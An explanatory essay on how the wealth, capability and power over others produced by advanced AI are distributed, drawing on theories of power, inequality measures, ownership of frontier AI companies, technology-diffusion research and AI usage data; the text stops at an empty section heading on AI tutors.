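# How the gains from advanced AI, and the power it gives over other people, are distributed across society

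## What is being distributed, and the two opposing views

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can make people richer, let them do things they could not do before, and give some of them more influence over others. These gains need not spread in the same way. If a town of a thousand people doubles everyone's supply of medicine, all of them may be better off. If the town gives everyone two votes instead of one, nobody has more say than before, because each person still holds a thousandth of the votes. A person can gain more say only by getting a larger share of the votes, which leaves a smaller share for everyone else.

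Much of the disagreement about who will gain from AI is over which of its products are like medicine, which can benefit everyone, and which are like votes, where giving one person more influence leaves others with less.

### Wealth, capability and power over others

A shopkeeper who uses a chatbot for her bookkeeping instead of paying an accountant gains a little wealth, and so does anyone who owns shares in the company that sells the chatbot. Capability means what a person or group can do with the AI systems they can use. A teenager who has never studied programming but can get an AI to write a working program has gained capability, even if the program never earns any money. Power over others is the ability to get other people to do things, or to decide how their lives go, whether or not they agree. A warehouse manager gains some of this power when new AI software lets him set every worker's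 shifts and quickly identify the slow workers.

The three can move in different directions for the same person. A payroll clerk might learn statistics from a free AI tutor while her employer buys an AI system that runs the payroll. She keeps her job and her wage. Her boss used to listen when she objected to a new rota, because nobody else could get the wages out on time, but now he has no need to. Her capability has gone up and her wealth has stayed the same, but she has lost influence at work, which a measure of only skills and pay would miss.

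Wentworth's *Three Notions of “Power”* describes Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, who received shows of submission from foreign envoys and sent them home with gifts often worth more than the ones they had brought. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, presumably became very rich when Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, but he had only 13 employees to command. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox in 1774 to protect them from smallpox. Louis XV of France, who had both authority and wealth, died of smallpox that year.

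Wentworth's names for what these men had are dominance, bargaining power and getting what you want, which correspond roughly to power over others, wealth and capability. A commenter on the essay added that people can turn one into another, which matters a good deal for AI. For example, someone can buy a gun and use it to extract money. So the three are separable but not independent, and a gain that starts out as wealth may later become one of the others.

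### Power to and power over

Part of the confusion comes from the word "power", which covers both curing a disease and commanding an army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes two kinds of definition. The first is what philosophers call *power to*, the ability to bring about results, which need not involve ruling anyone. Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good, and Hannah Arendt defined power as the human ability to act in concert. The second kind is *power over*. Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance, and for the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

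Theorists still disagree about whether "power over" is a kind of "power to", since imposing one's will is an ability, or something different. The answer makes little difference here, where the question is whether one person's gain must be another's loss. Gains in "power to" don't require such a loss, since one more person can learn to program without anyone else losing the ability.

Power over others is not harmful by definition either. Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, points out that Dahl's formula also applies to a conscientious teacher who gets a child to do what is good for the child. The worry about concentrated power is mostly about what people subject to it can do when those who hold it are not conscientious.

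Talk of "distributing" power can also mislead. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, held that power is a relation between people and that it is a mistake to treat it as something they possess in larger or smaller amounts. She is right that power can't be handed out like medicine. But the "distribution" of power need only mean who can make whom do what, and we can still ask whether AI changes that.

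### Collective and distributive power

In 1956 the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* that real power in the United States was concentrating in a small, privileged class. His fellow sociologist Talcott Parsons replied the next year. By Read's account, Parsons disputed some of Mills's facts, but his deeper complaint was that Mills counted only power over others. Parsons thought power was like wealth, in that people quarrel over how to divide it but "it also has to be produced".

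This led to a distinction between distributive and collective power. Distributive power is power "by A over B". Its amount is fixed, so one party gains only if another loses. The dictionary entry *collective and distributive power* summarises Parsons's idea of collective power as "the power of A and B together", which cooperation can increase for both. Suppose the people in the town with the votes learn to build a flood wall, which they could never do before. Each still has one vote in a thousand, but that vote now affects something larger, and they all have more control over the river. They still compete as much as before over whose fields the wall will protect.

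Parsons later extended the comparison to banking. Citizens trust a government with new powers much as depositors trust a bank with their savings, hoping that everyone will benefit from how it uses them. If that trust collapses, as in a run on a bank, everybody loses power at once. Read considers this still the most fully developed argument that power can grow, but sees a major gap in it. Parsons described growth in the power of a society as a whole and never explained how it reaches individuals. He also couldn't distinguish a society that pursues shared goals from one in which a privileged group passes off its own goals as everyone's. Mills could therefore have been right about America even if Parsons was right about the nature of power.

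With AI, a country might become far better at curing disease and building houses while fewer and fewer people decide whom to cure and where to build.

Mann (2012), in *Societies as organized power networks*, a chapter first published in 1986, adopted Parsons's distinction between collective and distributive power. The sociologist G. William Domhoff builds on Mann's work and sees the two kinds as intertwined. In *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, Domhoff (2012) argues that collective power came first. Members of small hunting and gathering societies kept ambitious leaders in check with gossip and shunning, and killed them if necessary. Once permanent hierarchies arose, ordinary members could no longer replace the people at the top. If Domhoff is right, the organisation that makes a group effective also tends to put someone in charge of it. An AI company is a fair modern example.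 Thousands of people, using several warehouses of computers, produce a system that none of them could have built alone, and a much smaller number decide what that system will do and for whom.

### Measures of inequality

Income and wealth have standard measures. The *labour share* is the part of national income paid for work, chiefly wages, salaries and benefits. The *capital share* is the part paid to owners of assets, as profit, interest and rent. The two add up to the whole, though statisticians have to judge how to divide the earnings of the self-employed, which mix both.

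The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequally people share a total, from 0 (all have the same) to 1 (one person has everything). To calculate it for income, take the average gap between two people drawn at random and divide it by twice the average income:

G = (average gap between two people) ÷ (2 × average income)

In a hypothetical country where everyone earns the same wage and one tenth of the population owns all the assets in equal parts, the formula for the Gini coefficient reduces to 0.9 times the capital share. With a labour share of 60%, the coefficient is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. If machines take over more of the work and the labour share drops to 40%, it rises to 0.54. But if everyone owned an equal share of the assets, the coefficient would be zero at any labour share. A falling labour share makes incomes less equal only because people own assets unequally, which is why some proposals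 for sharing the gains from AI focus on ownership rather than wages.

The Gini coefficient also doesn't measure how large incomes are or how far apart they are in money terms. If every income in the country doubles, the coefficient stays the same, although everyone can buy twice as much and the gap in money between owners and the rest has doubled too. Readers concerned with whether people can afford medicine will welcome that result, but those concerned with who can outspend whom at an election may not.

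No single number measures power over other people. In *Basics of Studying Power*, Domhoff recommends four imperfect signs of it: who has the most of what people value, who holds the important positions, who wins when groups disagree, and who has a reputation for power. Great wealth is an example of the first sign. It is evidence that a group has power, but Domhoff insists that it is not power itself.

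### Who owns and runs frontier AI

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. As of late 2026, a handful of companies build such models. The leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American, and their main foreign rivals are Chinese.

Ownership is clearest at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) draws on the prospectus to report that Amazon holds 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion at the offer price, and Google holds 13.4%, worth about $147 billion, both in non-voting shares.

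Control of Anthropic is distributed differently from its financial gains. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a single special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. That vote elects three of the board's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees appoint their own successors, elects the other four. The largest outside investors have a fortune but no vote. The founders also own other stock, and *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts them among the people the sale made enormously rich. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic was preparing extra votes for its founders to help insulate them from pressure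 by outside shareholders.

Amazon and Google have some power over Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over roughly the next decade, and Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but adds that this does not prove that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

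Other companies divide money and control differently. Large technology firms hold big but not controlling stakes in OpenAI (Siegler, 2026, *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*). Google owns its Gemini models outright.

Within a country, the more powerful groups are the founders, directors and trustees who control AI companies, the large shareholders in those companies, and the officials who can regulate them. The less powerful are people who live mainly on wages or benefits and encounter AI as customers, or as workers whose employers have bought it. Between countries, the more powerful states are those that have frontier developers, data centres and chip factories within their borders and can tax or command them. The less powerful states must buy access on terms set abroad.

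Many people already have little money or political power. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. It also argues that power is still fairly dispersed compared with what AI might bring, since no single company earns even 1% of the world's income.

### The two views

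People who hold the *trickle-down account* expect the benefits of AI to spread like those of earlier technologies, which reached the rich first and most other people later, through falling prices, imitation and growth. They expect AI to make expensive services such as health care and education cheap, and competition between developers to keep giving ordinary people access to better models. They think poor people can gain without rich people losing.

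On the opposing view, power over others is a *positional good*, meaning that its value to the holder depends on how much others have. One person can gain it only if another loses it. AI gives more power to whoever controls the best systems. It also weakens everyone who had influence because employers, rulers or armies needed their cooperation, and they do not regain that influence by getting cheap medicine.

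A person can accept much of both views. Read recalls that the mercantilists, who shaped economic policy in early modern Europe, thought wealth and power were both fixed, so a nation could enrich itself only by impoverishing its neighbours. The international relations scholar Robert Gilpin dropped their premise about wealth but kept the one about power. In his view, two states can both grow richer, but what matters in politics is how the gains change their relative positions. The two camps disagree mainly about whether wealth and capability also bring influence. The trickle-down account is much more reassuring if the payroll clerk's new skills eventually make her boss listen to her again than if they only enrich her life outside work.

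## The case that the benefits of new technology reach everyone

In 1984 Motorola began selling the first handheld mobile phone, for almost $4,000. Its battery lasted about half an hour of conversation. Today market traders in Kenya send each other money on phones that cost a tiny fraction of that. People who hold the trickle-down account think new technologies usually spread in this way, and they give four reasons:

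1. Early buyers pay high prices for a poor product, and their money pays for improving it.
2. Competing firms learn to make it in large quantities, and the price falls.
3. Other people and countries copy what the inventors learned, which costs less than discovering it again.
4. The economy grows, so people on low incomes earn more and can buy more.

These benefits take time to spread. The argument can still hold if the trader gets a phone long after the executive does, but that does little for people who die before the technology reaches them.

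### Silk stockings for factory girls

*Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), by the economist Joseph Schumpeter, argues that capitalism's typical achievement was to bring silk stockings, which Queen Elizabeth I owned, within reach of factory girls for less and less work, rather than to make more of them for queens. Factories that produce in bulk must sell in bulk, and the rich are too few to buy everything they make. Some modern advances would have helped the rich too, and Louis XIV might have envied a modern workman his dentist, but electric light adds little for someone who has plenty of candles and servants to light them.

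Schumpeter concluded from this that the shares of national income going to different groups, though hardly changed in a century when measured in money, had moved towards the poor when measured in what the money could buy. If the price of factory goods halves while servants' wages stay the same, a worker who spends everything on factory goods can buy twice as much. A rich man who spends half his income on servants and the rest on factory goods can buy only a third more.

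AI fits this pattern fairly well. Rich people can already easily get help from tutors, lawyers and doctors, so a cheap AI system that does part of those jobs is worth most to people who have no such help.

Schumpeter acknowledged that each wave of new industry brought "disturbance, losses and unemployment" before it brought cheap goods. He expected unemployment to persist under capitalism. But he calculated that another half century of growth at the old rate, starting from 1928, would end poverty by the standards of his day and make it easy to support people without work, though someone would still have to decide to do so.

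His fellow Austrian Hayek (1960), in *The Common Sense of Progress*, an extract from *The Constitution of Liberty*, argued that the rich have to get new goods first because nobody knows in advance which ones are worth having or how to make them cheaply. Rich people who buy early cars and refrigerators pay for the experiments, and their seemingly wasteful spending helps reveal what everyone will later want. Even a planned economy, he argued, would have to appoint some people to try new ways of living before the rest, and would end up about as unequal if it progressed as fast. He applied the same reasoning to countries, arguing that poor ones can copy in decades what took the West centuries because the West was free to advance first and make the mistakes.

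This is a good argument that somebody must get new technology first, but it does much less to show how far ahead they need to be. Hayek admitted that there was no practical way to measure the right amount of inequality, but he found it hard to see how anyone could be too far ahead as long as there were no large gaps between the steps on the income ladder. His evidence that equality holds a country back was that West Germany, Belgium and Italy were growing fast while Britain and Scandinavia, he thought, were stagnating. Scandinavian countries are now among the richest in the world, which makes this evidence less convincing.

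Investors, rather than rich customers buying early, expensive versions, paid for most of the development of AI chatbots, and ordinary people could use them almost at once. This is better for the public than the process Hayek described, since nobody had to wait for the price to fall. But unlike buyers of early refrigerators, investors in AI companies got a claim on future profits and sometimes a say in how the companies behave.

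### How much innovators keep

If competition cuts prices as the argument requires, innovators should keep only a small part of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated this share for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. When firms become more productive, their costs fall, and they can pass the savings on in lower prices or keep them as profit above the normal return on capital. Nordhaus could not value every invention separately, so he estimated the split from total productivity, prices and profits over the period.

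He concluded that innovators at first keep about 7% of an innovation's value, and that competition cuts that share by about a fifth each year, to about 2% after five years. Over the whole life of an innovation, innovators kept about 2.2% of its value and passed nearly all the rest to customers.

Suppose AI created $10 trillion of value a year and its innovators kept the same share:

$10 trillion × 0.022 = $220 billion a year

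If 10,000 people owned the innovating companies in equal parts, each would receive $22 million a year. The remaining $9.78 trillion, divided equally among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, would be worth about $1,200 a year each, more than the yearly income of someone living on $3 a day. So the existence of AI billionaires does not refute the trickle-down account, because large fortunes and wide benefits could exist together.

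Assuming an equal division overstates what the poorest people would gain, though. Lower prices help people in proportion to what they buy, and someone on $3 a day buys very little that AI makes cheaper. Nordhaus also counted only the extra profit from innovation, not the ordinary returns to owners of land, power stations and computer chips. And 2.2% is an average across half a century of American business, so a few dominant AI companies could easily keep a larger share. If they kept ten times as much, their owners would collect $2.2 trillion a year, and everyone else would still get more than three quarters of the value.

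### How long poorer countries waited

Hayek's claim that followers catch up can be checked against the history of particular technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, about the length of a working life.

However, a technology can arrive in a country without reaching most people there, as when the only telephone exchange is in the capital. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated when a technology arrives from how much people then use it. For example, they plotted the number of telephone lines in each country over time, adjusting for the size of its economy. The curves have much the same shape in every country. A country's curve sits further to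 the right if telephones arrived later, and lower if people there used them less, even allowing for the country's income.

For 25 technologies in 139 countries, the average delay between a technology's invention and its adoption was 42 years, and non-Western countries used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries the delays in poor countries shrank towards those in rich countries, as Hayek would have predicted, but the gap in use was wider for recent inventions than for old ones. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and Comin and Mestieri found that differences in the spread of technology could account for about three quarters of that increase. They did not try to explain why the gap in use had widened.

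Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that gaps between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4% a year, fast enough to halve in 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925. But a country that starts late can catch up quickly from almost nothing and still settle at a lower level of use than the leaders.

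Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, brought this work up to date in 2026 for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. A few of their estimates show how much the delays have shortened:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay in years | Use in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
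| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

On these figures, developing countries have overtaken rich ones in their use of 4G, and Fink and colleagues read the mobile results as evidence that developing countries are closing the historical gap. But the mobile data measure how many people live within range of a signal, so a village with a 4G mast counts as fully covered even if nobody there can afford a data plan. The figure for the internet, 44%, is much closer to the one for electricity than to the one for 4G.

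Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because it could run over the existing internet, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026). Countries still differ in how much they use it, though, and this kind of gap widened for most of the past two centuries.

The same report has evidence that weakens the idea that know-how is free to copy. When inventors in India combine existing techniques in a new way, other Indian inventors take 11 years on average to build on the result, while Americans take three. Inventors in Europe and the United States often reuse African inventions, but African inventors reuse little foreign technology. Patent records miss unpatented copying, so they probably make followers look slower than they are. Still, a published idea is worth most to people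 who have the engineers, laboratories and money to use it.

### Wages in early industrial Britain

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and its workers also had to wait decades to see much benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) cites his figures, which show that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30% higher by 1840.

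*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that the rate of profit doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century, and that profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of workers and landowners. After mid-century, wages began to rise in line with productivity. Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and profitable, and that factory owners reinvested their profits until there was enough capital to raise the demand for workers.

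In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell illustrates that last step with hammers. When hammers become more plentiful relative to the hands available to hold them, each hammer is worth less and each hand is worth more. Rich people who save and invest therefore bid up wages, whether or not they mean to. This is the strongest reason for expecting growth to reach workers, but it applies only while production needs workers. Trammell thinks full automation would end this effect, along with the main way poor countries catch up, which is importing equipment for workers who have too little of it.

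Other historians doubt that British employers took an unusual share of the gains. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agreed that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but found that labour's share of national income changed little. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a mill's weavers make 100 yards of cloth a week, which sells for £10, and earn £5 between them. New looms double their output, and competition halves the price of cloth. The mill still takes in £10 and pays £5, so the weavers' share is the same, and their wages would buy twice as much cloth. But if they spend their wages on bread and rent, and those cost what they did before, they live no better, and the gains go to people who buy a lot of cloth.

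Crafts argues that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank that favours new technology, used an earlier version of his study to argue that the period is a poor warning about technology. From 1770 to 1820, wages rose by 12% and output per worker by only 16%. This gap looks much smaller than Allen's partly because the dates leave out the 1820s and 1830s. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) adds that slow wage growth may count as a good outcome when the population was rising so quickly, because more workers competing for the same land and capital would normally have pushed wages down.

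According to the Economics Observatory, a British site where researchers explain economic questions, real wages fell significantly in the later eighteenth century, and violent labour disputes followed. Historians can agree that workers had to wait to benefit from new technology even if they disagree about why.

The cause of the delay matters for applying this history to AI. If the cause was slow productivity growth, a technology that raises productivity quickly could shorten the delay, but if labour-saving machines shifted income to their owners, better machines could lengthen it. Crafts says economists should look elsewhere for an example of rapid labour-saving progress badly damaging labour's share of income, which is fair. For the same reason, Britain's eventual recovery is weak evidence of what would happen after such progress.

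### Whether workers had to fight for their share

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson, draw on a thousand years of history to argue that the benefits of technology have never spread on their own. Mills made medieval farming more productive, but lords and monasteries controlled the mills and most peasants stayed poor. Early factory owners kept wages down and working days long.

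They argue that wages follow productivity only if new technology makes additional workers more valuable and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Average output can rise without meeting the first condition. If ten people with new machines can do what a hundred did before, output per worker has risen tenfold, but the employer may have no use for an eleventh worker. They argue that British wages rose later in the nineteenth century because railways and other industries created new kinds of work, and because reformers and workers won factory laws, legal unions and wider voting rights.

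The timing is a problem for the political half of this explanation. In Allen's data, wages begin to follow productivity around the middle of the nineteenth century, but most working men in British towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal position until 1871. Acemoglu and Johnson can reply that Parliament began restricting factory hours in the 1830s and 1840s, and that fear of unrest gave workers influence before they had votes. But real wages also rose in Imperial Germany, where the government suppressed socialist organisations for twelve years and did not answer to the elected parliament.

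Trammell's hammer example suggests another reply, which is that employers who need workers compete for them, and this raises wages even without a union. Trammell cites a review of 77 studies which found that machines had not been an easy substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Workers also gain as customers when goods get cheaper, as cotton did without anyone having to strike for it.

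Acemoglu and Johnson seem right that the gains from new technology are not shared automatically, and that institutions affected how long people waited for them and how they lived in the meantime. The evidence that worker power was the main cause of rising wages is weaker. Demand for labour also raised wages, and it gave unions their strength, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. By reducing that demand, AI could both lower wages and weaken unions.

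### What AI leaders promise and concede

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, bases his case mostly on falling prices. In his essay *Three Observations* (2025), he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and predicted that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone together had in 2025. At that rate, AI that costs $1,000 to use this year would cost $1 in three years, so poorer customers would not have to wait long for it. He conceded that technology does not make people equal by itself, and that the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong. He suggested that the remedy might include a "compute budget", an allowance of AI use for everyone on Earth.

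In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, proposed giving people a very capable AI that knows them well and helps them pursue their own aims. He said that rivals instead wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people living on handouts. A year earlier he had argued that releasing AI models for anyone to run would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. In the 2025 letter he conceded that Meta would have to be careful about what it released in this way, because of safety. That worry is reasonable, but it removes much of the earlier reassurance, because Meta can still decide what an assistant does if it runs on Meta's computers, even if the assistant is very useful to the person using it.

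Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote the most detailed version of this case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected AI to compress decades of medical progress into a few years, and hoped it could help poor countries grow by up to 20% a year. He was less sure that the benefits would spread than that AI would produce them. He also saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy and peace, which people would have to secure themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of experts' published statements, quotes his hope that democracies might turn superior AI into "a durable advantage" over autocracies. That kind of advantage can't reach everyone, because it requires other countries to be behind.

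All three men run companies that sell AI or give it away to attract customers, so their promises are weak evidence that the benefits will arrive. Their concessions are more informative, because they had less reason to make them. They worry about the balance between owners and workers, who may run the models, and which governments will dominate. None of them worries much that AI will stay too expensive.

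### Goods that cannot be copied

Better manufacturing gave factory girls stockings like the queen's, but it could not have given each of them her position. Almost every example in the classic texts is something that factories can make more of, such as cloth, boots, cars, radios and refrigerators, or something people can learn from one another.

Hayek noticed two exceptions. The first is personal service, since every household can have a full-time servant only if a great many people work as servants. Capable robots might remove this exception for cooking and cleaning, but not for people who want a human to give orders to. The second is politics. Hayek opposed egalitarianism, but he wrote that a society would be no better than an egalitarian one if those who rose first gained political power and used it to hold the rest down. He gave this possibility one sentence and did not ask whether the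 large fortunes he was defending might make it more likely.

Political power has sometimes spread to people who started with none. British women who worked in factories got the vote, some in 1918 and the rest in 1928, because campaigners pressed for it and Parliament changed the law. Falling prices had little to do with it. A factory worker could buy her first pair of stockings without making anyone else's worse, but her vote slightly reduced each existing voter's share of the total.

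## Who gets to use AI, and how far behind the best models they are

A student in Freetown with a cheap phone and a free chatbot account can get help that no student anywhere could get in 2021. Having that access doesn't settle whether she learns more, or how far her chatbot is behind the one a New York bank pays for or a model that its developer has never released.

This section distinguishes access, benefit and lag. *Access* means that people can use AI at all. *Benefit* means that using it leaves them better off. *Lag* is the gap, usually counted in months, between the AI they use and the best that exists. A student might have good access and learn a lot while using AI that is a year behind a bank's. That lag hardly matters when she is learning algebra, but where people compete, having better AI than one's rivals can matter more than how capable that AI is.

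### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts with anonymous usage records from its own software, then adjusts for internet access, population and people who use other devices. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 147 economies and found that AI use rises strongly with national income.

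For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share at 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4% in Singapore, 47.8% in France and 31.3% in the United States, which ranked only 21st although its companies build the leading models. Microsoft's second-quarter figure for the whole world was 18.8%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The two editions together give this comparison between the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and the Global South:

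| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide that Microsoft describes as widening has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has barely moved. A gap in points usually grows while a technology is new because the leaders are adding users fastest, even if the followers later catch up. So these figures are compatible with both Hayek's expectation that poor countries will catch up and the lasting gaps in use that Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies.

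The estimates are least certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft has little data, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

Part of the gap in AI use comes from unequal internet access. By Microsoft's figures, about 90% of people in the North have internet access, compared with about 66% in the South. If the South had the same level of access as the North, and the share of its internet users who use AI stayed the same, about 21% of its people would use AI instead of 15.4%. That would close nearly half the gap. This estimate is probably optimistic, since people who are still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling than those already online.

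Language is another obstacle. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, fewer people use AI in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text to train on. But the language gap is easier to fix than missing power lines. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose by 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft attributes much of the increase to models getting better at Korean.

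In a count of users, someone who asked a chatbot one question counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Anthropic measures the amount of use instead, though only for its own model, Claude. Its usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country whose two shares are equal scores 1. In September 2025 Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria. Anthropic also found that countries with 1% more income per person tended to use Claude 0.7% more, so a country ten times as rich as another would typically use it about five times as much (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

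That inequality has not shrunk. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) added up every country's use per person and found that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of the total, up from 45% in the previous edition. Within the United States the gap narrowed, as the share of the ten states with the highest use fell from 40% to 38%.

Claude is an extreme case, however. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that computing and mathematical jobs account for roughly 30% of Claude use but only 4% of American employment. ChatGPT has a much broader range of users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzes OpenAI's internal records, using software rather than people to read the messages. It reports about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, around a tenth of the world's adults, and faster growth in low-income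 countries than in rich ones. An early gap between men's and women's use had also mostly closed.

Faster growth in poor countries is consistent with the widening gap Microsoft reports, because the gap is measured in percentage points. If use rises from 1% to 4% in a poor country and from 30% to 36% in a rich one, the number of users quadruples in the first and grows by only a fifth in the second, but the gap between them widens from 29 points to 32.

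### Falling prices

AI of a given quality gets cheaper very quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of models that do about as well on a test of general knowledge as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. A million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words of English, cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. The price fell more than 280-fold in under two years, faster than the tenfold a year that Altman described.

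One reason is competition from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers of closed models keep the parameters to themselves and sell access as a service. A January 2025 analysis in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. The savings are smaller close to the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed one, at 60% of the price.

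This is how supporters of the trickle-down account hope AI will spread, but it applies only to last year's AI. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, costs drop dramatically once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Someone who needs a letter translated can wait for the price to fall, but a drug company racing a rival will pay for the newest model.

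Better-paid work also uses more AI. In Anthropic's June data, a typical work conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as one about tasks from the worst-paid third. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many as the median conversation. The small daily allowance on a free account may be enough for recipes and letters but run out long before an app is finished.

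### Who does better with AI

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers most comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced improved by about a third, while the best agents got slightly faster but the quality of their work declined slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

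The assistant had learned from records of past chats, including those of the company's best agents, so it could pass their methods on to beginners. The best agents had little to learn from it, and they had helped train a tool that made their skill less rare. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors ask whether companies should pay workers for helping to train such tools.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI business mentor, built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. The others got a standard business guide. After five months, the mentor had made no difference to business performance on average. It raised performance by about 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start and lowered it by about 8% for those whose businesses had been doing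 badly. Both groups asked for plenty of advice, but an exploratory analysis suggests that the struggling owners asked about harder problems.

A support agent can usually see when an AI's suggestion doesn't answer the customer, but a shopkeeper who gets bad advice about prices may not find out for months. Suppose an AI offers her ten ideas, of which five would each add $10 to her profits and five would each cost her $10. If she can tell which are good, she adopts only those and gains $50. If she can't, and tries all ten, she gains nothing and has wasted her time. If the bad ideas sound more exciting and she tries more of them than the good ones, she loses money.

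AI narrows skill gaps when it supplies what less skilled people lack, and widens them when using it well takes skill. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reported that higher-skilled workers were benefiting more than beginners, perhaps because they could fill in what Claude didn't know. Using AI is also a skill. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, experienced Claude users succeed at their tasks about 10% more often, but this could partly reflect who took up Claude early rather than what they learned from using it. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports Anthropic's warning that early users' advantage could reinforce itself if skill with AI builds up over time.

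### Three trials of AI tutors

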